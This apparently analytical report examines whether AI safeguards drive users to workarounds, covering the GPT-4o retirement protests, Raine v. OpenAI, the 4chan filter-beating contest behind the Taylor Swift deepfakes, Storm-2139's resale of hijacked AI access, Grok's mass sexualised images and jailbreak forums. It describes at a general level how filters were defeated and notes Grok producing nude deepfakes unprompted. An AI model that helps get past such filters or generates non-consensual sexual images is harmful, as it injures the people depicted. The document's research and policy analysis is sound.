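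Grief was one of several reasons users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment, such as companionship, in 402 of them (27%). Other users had built GPT-4o into their work and objected to losing a tool without notice. Paying customers in particular resented losing their choice of model, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

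A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. Roughly 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it, 11% were about collective action, and 10% were about users' rights and AI governance. Like Replika's users, these people were mostly trying to change the company's mind. However, a protest hashtag is a poor place to look for workarounds, because someone who had found one had no reason to reveal it to OpenAI.

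*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement of what the newer model could do. Its title implies that the newer models were not colder, as users had complained. But only 27% of posts in the smaller study showed signs of attachment, so grief can't easily account for the whole campaign. A user whose carefully tuned way of working breaks overnight has a reasonable complaint even if the new model is better on average.

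The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its removal. If so, a very agreeable chatbot will be harder for its provider to correct later, because the users most affected by a fault will also be the ones defending it.

In September 2025 OpenAI began passing sensitive or distressed conversations to a more cautious model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. This fallback was nearly invisible at first. Users noticed a change in tone, compared experiences, and accused OpenAI of secretly replacing the model they were paying for. The company then explained that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if asked.

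OpenAI had a serious reason for the switch. It estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Because that rate is so low, if a classifier caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, nearly nine in ten of the people it switched would not have been at risk. OpenAI hasn't published its error rates, and they may be much lower.

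A provider can accept more false positives when it falls back to another model than when it refuses, because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer. But someone attached to GPT-4o valued its manner as much as the information, and a sudden change of tone after a sad remark could feel like a punishment for making it. An open notice would have spared users from having to work out what had happened, though it might also have taught them which remarks to avoid. That would be bad if it led people in real distress to hide it.

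OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still several hundred thousand people. OpenAI also ended developers' access to the model that month, which closed an obvious way for those users to reach it through another program.

### OpenAI's plan for adult content

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had restricted the chatbot out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He had taken the same view of jailbreakers in 2023, saying that people would have less need to get round the rules if they had more control.

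OpenAI postponed the change from December to early 2026, and in March put it on hold with no new date. The change would have been a good test of Altman's view, because many ChatGPT jailbreaks are meant to produce sexual content, and OpenAI could have checked whether adults stopped using them once OpenAI allowed it.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual conversations, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). Unlike Character.AI's rule, this leaves teenagers a chatbot to talk to, so they have less to gain by lying about their age. The protections still depend on OpenAI knowing which users are teenagers.

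### Did relaxing a rule reduce workarounds?

Luka and OpenAI both restored something they had removed, but nobody appears to have counted workarounds before and after they did so. The only evidence of the effect is therefore what users did next.

| Service | What users lost | What they got back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replika | Erotic role-play, February 2023 | The same feature in March, for people who had joined before February |
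| Character.AI | Open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Other features, such as Stories |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o, August 2025 | The same model within days, for paying users, until February 2026 |

Once Replika lifted the block for users with older accounts, they no longer needed to coax their companions around it, so the change very probably reduced workarounds among them. It can't have reduced workarounds among new users, because they were still blocked.

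Users continued to campaign for GPT-4o after OpenAI restored the model. They had new grievances after the September switching and again after the model's final removal. They had learned that protest worked, but also that OpenAI could take the model away again. A concession that the company can withdraw at any time may keep a group together by giving members a reason to stay organised.

Relaxing the rule isn't always an option. Teenagers on Character.AI might stop lying about their age if the company let them chat again, but the company would be giving up the protection the rule was meant to provide. Counting workarounds is a sensible way to judge a safeguard only if the count is considered alongside the number of people the safeguard was meant to protect.

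### Raine v. OpenAI and responsibility for vulnerable users

A safeguard against self-harm is meant to protect the user who gets around it, whereas a filter on bomb-making is meant to stop an attacker. Suspending an attacker's account is reasonable, but suspending the account of a user who gets around a self-harm safeguard could cut off someone in a crisis.

Vulnerable users also come to harm without getting around any safeguards. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes a teenager who told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage, after which it continued to use sexual language. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old, died by suicide, and her mother filed a lawsuit in June 2026. It alleges that Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times and that OpenAI's safety systems never intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed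 GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. No court has yet tested these claims.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, that August. The two sides in Raine v. OpenAI dispute whether the company is less responsible if a vulnerable teenager gets past its safeguards.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributes the harm, at least in part, to Raine's "misuse" and to unauthorised, unintended or unforeseeable use. OpenAI's terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm or bypass its safeguards. The company says that Raine had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, that people he turned to ignored him, and that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. It has filed fuller records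 under seal.

Raine's parents argue that OpenAI sold a defective product, put profit before children's safety and failed to warn families of known dangers. They say ChatGPT encouraged their son, Adam. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response disturbing and said it blamed Adam for using ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

Much may depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. In American product-liability law, misuse generally protects a manufacturer less if the manufacturer should have expected it. Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests that trying again after a refusal is common, so a company has good reason to expect it from a determined teenager. OpenAI can reply that no safeguard stops everyone, and that a company shouldn't be liable whenever someone persists after it has warned them, refused and pointed them to help. That reply is stronger the harder the safeguards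 were to get past, but the public can't judge this while the conversations are sealed.

The case apparently remains undecided, and no court is known to have ruled on the misuse argument. By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated proceeding in California, according to IBTimes UK, and in November Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still listed Raine among the suits against the company. Thubron reports that after the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with anyone under 18, then relaxed some of its other mental health restrictions a month later.

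## Sexualised images of real people: 4chan, Storm-2139 and Grok

A filter on sexualised images of real people, unlike a safeguard against self-harm, protects someone other than the user, usually a woman who doesn't know about the request. That makes it much easier to justify than a block on fictional romance or violence. In two of the cases below, people worked hard to get past such a filter or paid others to do it, while in the third most people could get the images just by asking for them.

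### The contest on 4chan

404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* reports that making AI images of the singer six years earlier took thousands of pictures of her face, powerful hardware and a lot of patience. By early 2024, people could make them with free online tools from large technology companies. Because the images were now much easier to make, preventing them depended much more on the tools' filters.

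Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) found 4chan users making antisemitic pictures with Microsoft's free image generator three months before the Swift images appeared. AI Dungeon stories had leaked on the same anonymous forum in 2021.

Graphika, a company that studies disinformation, traced the Swift images to one 4chan community. According to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024), the community's members had competed daily for weeks to defeat the filters on popular image generators and produce sexual pictures of famous women. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) reports that the thread's instructions were to share tips and be creative. Members rewarded each other with compliments and requests to see the prompt. One user complained about getting a picture of a celebrity in a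 swimsuit when they wanted her nude.

Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said that these people saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". This is very close to the rival account, in which a safeguard gives existing opponents a target. Nothing in Graphika's findings suggests that the contestants joined after a chatbot wrongly refused them something harmless.

The filters did contribute to the contest, because users were competing to beat them. But many people wanted such images even where there was no filter to beat. Graphika's *A Revealing Picture* counted more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023 to the websites of 34 services that "undress" people in photographs. Graphika attributes the growth of these services mainly to open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions.

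### From a forum thread to 45 million views

The first sexually explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the 4chan thread on 6 January 2024. Such images reached Telegram, a messaging app, around 17 January and X a day later, and they went viral on X the following week. According to Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, 404 Media found that the images had spread to X from a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women, and that the group's tools included a free Microsoft image generator.

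One image stayed on X for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says*. NBC New York reports 27 million views in 19 hours, but may have counted different posts. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. So a good part of the harm came from slow moderation on X, and no filter on an image generator could have prevented that harm once the picture existed.

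Microsoft added protections to Designer, its image tool, after 404 Media's reporting. A spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* said that people who repeatedly tried to make prohibited content could lose access. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the images "alarming and terrible" in an interview reported by NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media*. OpenAI denied that anyone had made the images with its tools. It said it removed the most explicit material from its image model's training data and declined requests naming a public figure. That last rule also blocks harmless cartoons of politicians, though this is a small harm compared with what happened to Swift.

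The community targeted some actresses, politicians and other singers more often than Swift, but few of them had fans who would flood X with supportive posts to bury the fakes.

### Where the forum went next

Two years later, the same boards had largely stopped trying to get around the companies' filters. In *Abusing Athletes*, López G. describes 4chan users making sexual images of female athletes during the 2026 Winter Olympics with AI models running on their own computers. She attributes the change to easier access to such tools and stronger moderation by mainstream AI services.

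For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts from 4chan's board for adult requests over 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people. Most were made with open models, and the researchers found only a small number of cases where someone had jailbroken a mainstream service.

The filters probably did more than move the abuse elsewhere, because running a model at home takes equipment and know-how that most people on the board lack. Most of them post a photograph and wait for one of a few skilled members to respond. One such member posted 780 items. Having only a few people who can make the images puts at least some limit on how many are made.

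Undressing websites weaken that limit because they require no skill. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* reports that these services were still adapting to regulation and moderation in early 2026. Teaching also weakens the limit. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 submissions on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan, experienced members taught newcomers to make images themselves. On Reddit, promoters steered curious users towards paid apps, and some earned commissions. Instruction and advertising turned newcomers into producers, and refusals seem to have had little to do with it.

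Cui and colleagues estimate that 55.8% of the people in these images aren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The earlier figure is a poor baseline because MrDeepFakes, the main site in that research, allowed only celebrities as targets. The researchers' method for recognising celebrities was also right only 88% of the time in a test of 100 images. Still, requests for pictures of non-celebrities outnumbered requests for pictures of celebrities by nearly three to one, and they often concerned people the requester knew. The images rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so many of the women in them may never learn that they exist.

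### Storm-2139

Unlike the 4chan contestants, who worked for compliments, Storm-2139 charged money. Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for an international network that it sued in December 2024. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* alleges that members collected customers' login details that had leaked onto public websites and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Members then allegedly altered what the services would produce and resold the access, with instructions for making prohibited content such as sexual images of celebrities.

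Microsoft divides the network into three groups. Creators built the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images. With this division, users needed no more skill than visitors to the prompt-sharing websites of 2023 did, and creators never had to make abusive images themselves.

It isn't clear how many people used the network. According to an email sent to Microsoft's lawyers, one of the network's services had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspects that some of the emails its lawyers received came from members trying to blame each other.

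Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website important to the operation. When the filings became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the defendants were and turned on one another. Some published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

Claims Journal (2025) reports that at the end of February Microsoft identified defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two more members, in Illinois and Florida, to protect possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. No outcome for any of the defendants seems to be public, so the account above still rests on Microsoft's allegations.

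Microsoft says its lawsuit was a powerful deterrent, citing the panic among the members. The panic suggests that they feared exposure, but Microsoft gives no count of images to show whether people made fewer as a result. A civil judgment in Virginia would also be difficult to enforce against someone in Iran.

The restrictions created part of this business, since nobody would pay to get past a filter that didn't exist. But the sellers were also offering expensive computing on someone else's account, which would have found buyers anyway. The safeguards were useful to Microsoft in court too, because the company could point out that the abuse "required deliberate efforts to bypass our safeguards", which makes it hard for a defendant to claim an innocent mistake.

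### Grok and the request in public

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Users could ask Grok's X account in a public post to alter a photograph, and Grok then posted the result publicly.

There had been earlier warnings about Grok. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media report from May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in images posted publicly on X. That August, according to The Verge, Grok's "spicy" video mode produced nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift without anyone asking for nudity. In January 2024, by contrast, 4chan's contestants had spent weeks trying to get such pictures out of other companies' tools.

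On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

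There are two good estimates of how many of these were sexualised, one by Conger and colleagues for The New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images analysed | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | A random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
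| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3 million of 4.6 million |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center also used AI, and counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995 of the 20,000 images.

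The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could have put that estimate anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither total is a count of victims. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center didn't see the prompts or the original photographs and couldn't tell who had consented. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* notes that by the second week a sizeable share of the visible requests seemed to come from adult performers asking Grok to undress them in their own pictures. But if only a tenth of the 1.8 million images of women were made without consent, that would still be 180,000 in nine days, whereas MrDeepFakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough, since a pornographic video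 is usually a worse violation than a picture in a bikini.

Grok's images could also do harm that a picture on an obscure forum usually can't because, as DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out, users could request one in a direct reply to the woman they wanted to harass, where she and her followers would see it. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised picture of herself. Writers for The Atlantic, quoted in Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, thought that users were imitating one another and showing off. If so, they were after much the same reward as the 4chan contestants, but didn't have to get around any safeguards first.

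### What X restricted and what governments did

X first limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, on 8 January. Critics said this turned the abuse into a premium feature. On 14 January, X barred all users from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, but it still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

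X's new rules did more to stop public humiliation than to stop people making sexual content, because they didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make it in private. Wired, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, reviewed about 1,200 links to material from the app and website and found videos far more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

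They also did little for people whose images were already online. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. The European Commission called Grok's output illegal and asked X to keep relevant documents until the end of 2026. Some countries, including Malaysia, banned Grok. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) reports that some of the bans ended after safety measures were in place. The bans seem to have produced the quickest result, possibly because a company loses users as soon as a ban begins, while an investigation may take years.

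The United States already had a relevant law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a complaint. Indicator doubted that the law would cover bikini pictures, which made up much of what Grok produced. The law also leaves victims to find and report each image. Suing may be difficult too, because a victim who asks Grok to delete a fake nude might then have to bring her case in a court of Musk's choosing, according to Ars Technica.

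By July 2026 Grok was harder to misuse. The security firm Mindgard could still get sexual and violent images from it with a jailbreak, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the same prompt (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). A lawsuit over sexual deepfakes of children was still pending.

### Did the restrictions cause the harm?

| Case | How people got the images | Who did the skilled work | Known scale |
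| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4chan and Telegram, January 2024 | By competing to defeat filters | The contestants | More than 45 million views of one image |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | By buying access to altered services | A few toolmakers and sellers | Unknown |
| Grok, December 2025 to January 2026 | Mostly by asking | Nobody | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |

Grok had the weakest restrictions and by far the most abuse, which suggests that restrictions were not the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because Grok also had better technology than the tools of 2024, a huge audience and an owner who advertised the feature. Publicity clearly mattered, since the editing feature was already two days old when Musk's post set off the surge. But if Grok had refused to undress people, the publicity would have led to many refusals instead of these images.

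Musk himself seems to have thought Grok was too restricted. According to Indicator, CNN reported that the surge followed a meeting where he expressed frustration with the limits on Grok's image and video tools.

A narrower version of the claim is that restrictions create adversarial communities, whatever their effect on the amount of abuse. The 4chan contest gives this some support. But when the filters became harder to beat, the boards moved to models without filters. People who mainly enjoyed beating filters would have had little reason to move, so many of the members probably wanted the pictures more than the challenge. The membership may have changed in two years, but for people like these, relaxing the filter would just give them the pictures.

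The Telegram community that 404 Media had followed for a couple of years also exchanged ways round Grok's limits. One member complained that too many people were using Grok openly under women's posts, which would "destroy grok fakes", and wanted it kept to private groups. The member evidently expected public abuse to bring stricter safeguards, as it soon did. This community was tiny compared with the number of people who simply asked Grok for sexualised images, so the number of people jailbreaking a service can be a very misleading guide to how much harm the service does.

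The best evidence that a restriction increased demand concerns the Take It Down Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared 4chan's board for adult requests with a weighted mix of other forums. After the Act passed, the board received on average about 3,294 more posts than the comparison predicted, and 86% of a sample of its posts asked for AI-made sexual images of real people.

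Reactance could explain the increase, but so could news coverage of the law, or the closure of MrDeepFakes on 4 May 2025, which left its users looking for somewhere else to go. The statistical evidence is also weak. The board's result was the most extreme of ten, which would happen by chance one time in ten, and posting was returning to its earlier trend by about 19 May. Medeiros and colleagues found later that year that many members knew about the new laws and weren't worried by them, which doesn't seem much like a reaction to losing a freedom.

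Softer refusals would probably achieve little with these users. The contestant who got a swimsuit had received a partial answer and only complained about it. But X's rule of 14 January also blocks people who have a right to the image, such as someone who wants to retouch their own beach photograph, because Grok can't easily tell whether the user is the person in the picture. A few of these people may look for a workaround.

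## Closing the forums: Reddit's ban and the move elsewhere

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a public forum where people had been sharing ways to get around ChatGPT's refusals since 2023. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that the forum had more than 229,000 members. That was about 17 times the 13,500 that Shen and colleagues had reported two years earlier. The number of active users was surely lower, because Reddit's count includes people who joined and never came back.

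### The rule Reddit cited

Visitors to the forum found a notice that it had broken Rule 8. In an archived copy of Reddit's content policy, Rule 8 prohibits breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. A later clarification from Reddit covers scraping data without permission, keeping copies of posts that users have deleted, running bots that don't identify themselves and creating accounts in bulk. It doesn't mention jailbreaks. The rule is an odd fit because posting a way to make ChatGPT write erotica doesn't obviously stop anyone from using Reddit.

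Wired's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* described users advising each other on how to alter photographs of clothed women. According to The Star's *Tech users exploit Google OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (2025), one Reddit user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and someone did. Reddit removed the request and the fake after Wired alerted it. A Reddit spokesperson told Wired that the site's rules prohibit "nonconsensual intimate media" and that Reddit had banned the forum where the exchange took place.

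The Star doesn't name the forum. Shopifreaks' newsletter summary, *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025), gives r/ChatGPTJailbreak as an example of the communities involved. But the notice on the forum cited Rule 8, not Reddit's separate rule against sharing intimate images of people without their consent.

Reddit did not explain the ban more fully, so people guessed at the reason. Some thought that jailbreak prompts might interfere with Reddit's deals to share data with companies like OpenAI. PiunikaWeb suspected a coordinated effort by Reddit, X and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The only evidence for either guess is the timing. A more likely guess is that Reddit acted because of the bikini pictures, since it was answering a journalist's questions about them around the time of the ban.

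Bans like this one are rare. Reddit reports that 76.7% of the communities it banned in the second half of 2025 were spam, and that 98.4% of the remaining bans were largely due to a lack of moderation. All other reasons account for about 0.4% of bans, or one in 270. The jailbreak forum presumably belongs in this group, unless Reddit counted it as spam.

One user complained on X that Reddit had given the forum no warning. For a member who had only asked how to get a gory scene past a filter, the ban was much like a chatbot's rigid refusal, because it came with no usable reason and applied regardless of what that member had done.

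### X's new terms

X announced new terms of service on 16 December 2025, to take effect on 15 January 2026. In *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), X tells users that they are responsible for their prompts and the AI's responses, and mentions "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator drew attention to these prohibitions. According to PiunikaWeb, the new terms forbid jailbreaking, "prompt engineering" and prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a model reads) when the aim is to override safety controls. Users who break the rule could lose their accounts.

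X had a more direct stake than Reddit because X's owner also makes Grok. X announced the terms about two weeks before the wave of sexualised Grok images began, so the wave can't have prompted them. The rule wouldn't have prevented much of the wave either, because most people got the images just by asking.

Taken literally, the rule could also apply to a researcher who tests Grok without permission. It is less clear whether X would use it against someone who only posts a jailbreak for another company's chatbot.

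### Where the members went

Within hours of the Reddit ban, PiunikaWeb reported that displaced users were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single owner can delete them. The report named no servers, gave no numbers, and came too early to show where people settled. Discord is a plausible destination, since well-known jailbreakers already ran large servers there, but nobody seems to have published a count.

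Most of the 229,000 members may not have moved elsewhere. If about one member in 74 posted jailbreaks, as in 2023, the forum had some 3,100 contributors, and everyone else mostly read, commented or copied. Contributors had an audience and a reputation to rebuild. Someone who visited only when ChatGPT refused a request might have found the page gone and not looked for another.

### A trade spread over several sites

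Open Measures, a company that searches social platforms for signs of threats, published research in 2026 on where jailbreakers gather. According to IT Brew's summary, *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They promote them on X, often with links to Discord, so the new terms evidently didn't end the advertising.

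This division of labour is plausible, but IT Brew reports no counts of posts, users or sales to support it. The report's author, Ryan Aliapoulios, described his view of X as "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". IT Brew's example of a sale on Telegram involves stolen company data, not jailbreaks.

Earlier cases fit the pattern only partly. The fake pictures of Taylor Swift spread from 4chan to Telegram and then X, but 4chan users had also done the development work that Open Measures attributes to Discord.

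Two other security companies have reported jailbreak activity on several of these sites. Both sell protection against online threats, so they benefit if customers think the danger is large. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, lists forums, GitHub repositories, Telegram channels, private messages and marketplace-style conversations that Bitsight observed between July 2025 and July 2026. She says much of the early material was unverified and often didn't work.

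ZeroFox's June 2026 *Flash Report* describes offers of jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude models on a Telegram channel and discussion of newer models on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. ZeroFox calls these jailbreaks "alleged". An advertisement doesn't prove that a jailbreak works, and a cheated buyer can't easily complain to the authorities about an illicit product.

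Selling jailbreaks gives people a reason to keep them secret, even if many of the offers are fraudulent. Walker and the other early DAN writers wanted people to see and copy their work. A seller loses income when a method becomes public, because customers can get it for free and the provider may block it. A ban on open forums therefore removes some of the free jailbreaks that sellers compete with.

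### How extremists joined in

Some of the people in these exchanges had political aims. Molas and Lopes (2024) wrote *Say it’s only fictional* for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague. They monitored dozens of far-right groups and threads on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit from late 2023 to the summer of 2024. They searched for mentions of AI, collected more than 100 posts with 7,082 replies, and kept 337 relevant messages, comments and images for analysis.

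The report describes far-right groups where the conversation turned to AI, and AI groups where members discussed making far-right material. In both, people asked which tool to use or how to get past a restriction, and others answered, tested ideas together and voted on them. These users wanted to get past the safeguards to make propaganda. Nothing in the report suggests that they became extremists, or even jailbreakers, because a chatbot had refused them something harmless.

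Users banned from an AI service told the others what had triggered the ban, how long it lasted and where they had gone next. Some moved to tools with weaker safeguards to make their material, then returned to the popular sites to spread it because the audience was there. Losing a Reddit forum may therefore be worse for a propagandist than losing an image generator, though someone who only wants a forbidden answer doesn't need an audience.

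The bans still made life harder for these users. One said that Bing, whose image generator many of them used, had banned almost everyone in a thread with 23 posters. Others needed several attempts to get a result that had once been easy. Users also became more secretive, telling each other to share prompts privately instead of in public threads.

Some paid others to make the material, at prices from $2 a post to $25 for five minutes' work. Molas and Lopes calculate that someone charging the higher price for eight hours without a break could earn $2,400 a day, but they don't show that anyone had nearly enough customers to do so.

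The study gives better evidence of how these users cooperated than of how many there were or how much they achieved. Molas and Lopes chose groups that were already far-right and messages that were already about AI, so they can't say what share of jailbreakers were extremists. They also had to infer a lot from what users wrote. When one user complained that the music generator Udio had produced only 32 seconds of a song and ignored the lyrics, they attributed this to a safeguard, but it could just as well have been an ordinary fault.

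Extremists may also need such groups less than they did in 2024, because some open models are available with their safeguards already removed, and banning a forum doesn't cut off access to them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* deals partly with such models, and 23 of the 27 models it tested were open.

### What earlier bans achieved

Nobody seems to have measured the effects of the r/ChatGPTJailbreak ban, but researchers have studied earlier bans on other kinds of community. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment. The two best known were devoted to mocking fat people and to racism against Black people. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues used more than 100 million Reddit posts and comments to study what happened to the members of these two forums. They compiled lists of hateful words typical of each and compared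 the members' later behaviour with that of similar users who hadn't belonged.

More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of the hateful words by at least 80%. Many moved to other forums on Reddit, but hate speech in those forums didn't rise significantly. The ban worked for Reddit, but the researchers couldn't follow the people who left for other websites, where they may have been just as hateful.

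In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that grew to more than 790,000 subscribers. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who resented their lack of sexual relationships. The researchers found that both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after moving.

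The people who moved from r/The_Donald used more of the language that the researchers associated with toxicity and radicalisation. Their new site was smaller, and its members appeared more extreme.

The results on Instagram were less encouraging. In 2012 it blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered spellings of the tags, which became more elaborate over time. Posts with the altered tags attracted 15 to 30% more participation and support, and focused more on self-harm. The most committed users may have been the first to adopt the new spellings, so this doesn't prove that the restrictions made anyone worse.

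Reddit's bans probably had a different effect from Instagram's restrictions because they closed the forums where members met, so members had to find each other again elsewhere. Instagram restricted some words but left accounts, followers and pictures in place. The ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak is closer to Reddit's earlier bans, unless the same people can open a new forum under a slightly different name.

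A group can become more extreme on average without anyone in it changing. Suppose a forum has 900 casual members and 100 committed ones. After a ban, 5% of the casual members and 60% of the committed ones follow it to a new site. The new group has only 105 members, a drop of almost 90%, but 60 of them are committed, so the committed share has risen from 10% to 57%.

The people who remain may also change. They no longer hear from the casual members who might have objected to the worst ideas, and they share a grievance against the company that expelled them. Reactance would add to this, since the ban takes away a place they valued and were used to.

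### One method, many users

The studies of hate forums suggest that Reddit's ban reduced the number of people who share jailbreaks, but it is less certain that the ban reduced the harm. A hateful forum does more harm the more people post in it and read it, so losing most of its members clearly helps. With jailbreaks, one skilled person can supply thousands of others, and a single leak can make a private method public again. In Shen and colleagues' data, 28 accounts had shared nearly a fifth of the jailbreaks. If people like these moved to Discord, the supply may hardly have changed.

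Unlike posts in a hate forum, a jailbreak stops working when the provider blocks it, so how long it lasts matters as much as how many people have it. The invented figures below compare a jailbreak posted on an open forum with one that circulates in private groups after a ban. They assume the ban drives away nine tenths of the users but only a fifth of those who mean harm.

| | Open forum | Private groups |
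| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Users who mean harm | 200 | 160 |
| Days until the provider blocks it | 14 | 60 |
| Days of use, all users together | 280,000 | 120,000 |
| Days of use by those who mean harm | 2,800 | 9,600 |

In this example, total use falls by more than half, but harmful use more than triples. The result depends mostly on the third row. With 160 harmful users, the private jailbreak does more harm than the public one only if it keeps working for more than 17.5 days.

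There is little evidence on whether secrecy keeps jailbreaks working that much longer. The secretive Discord users of 2023 kept their prompts off public websites for more than three months, but many public jailbreaks also kept working for months that year. If a provider would take 60 days to block a public jailbreak anyway, hiding it gives its users no extra time, and the ban reduces harmful use by a fifth.

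The severity of the harm matters too. A tenfold drop in users is a real improvement if the worst outcome is an obscene story, but if it is a serious cyberattack, one capable person with a working method may matter more than all the casual users together. A ban can't do much about that person, who could have copied the method before the forum closed or bought it afterwards.

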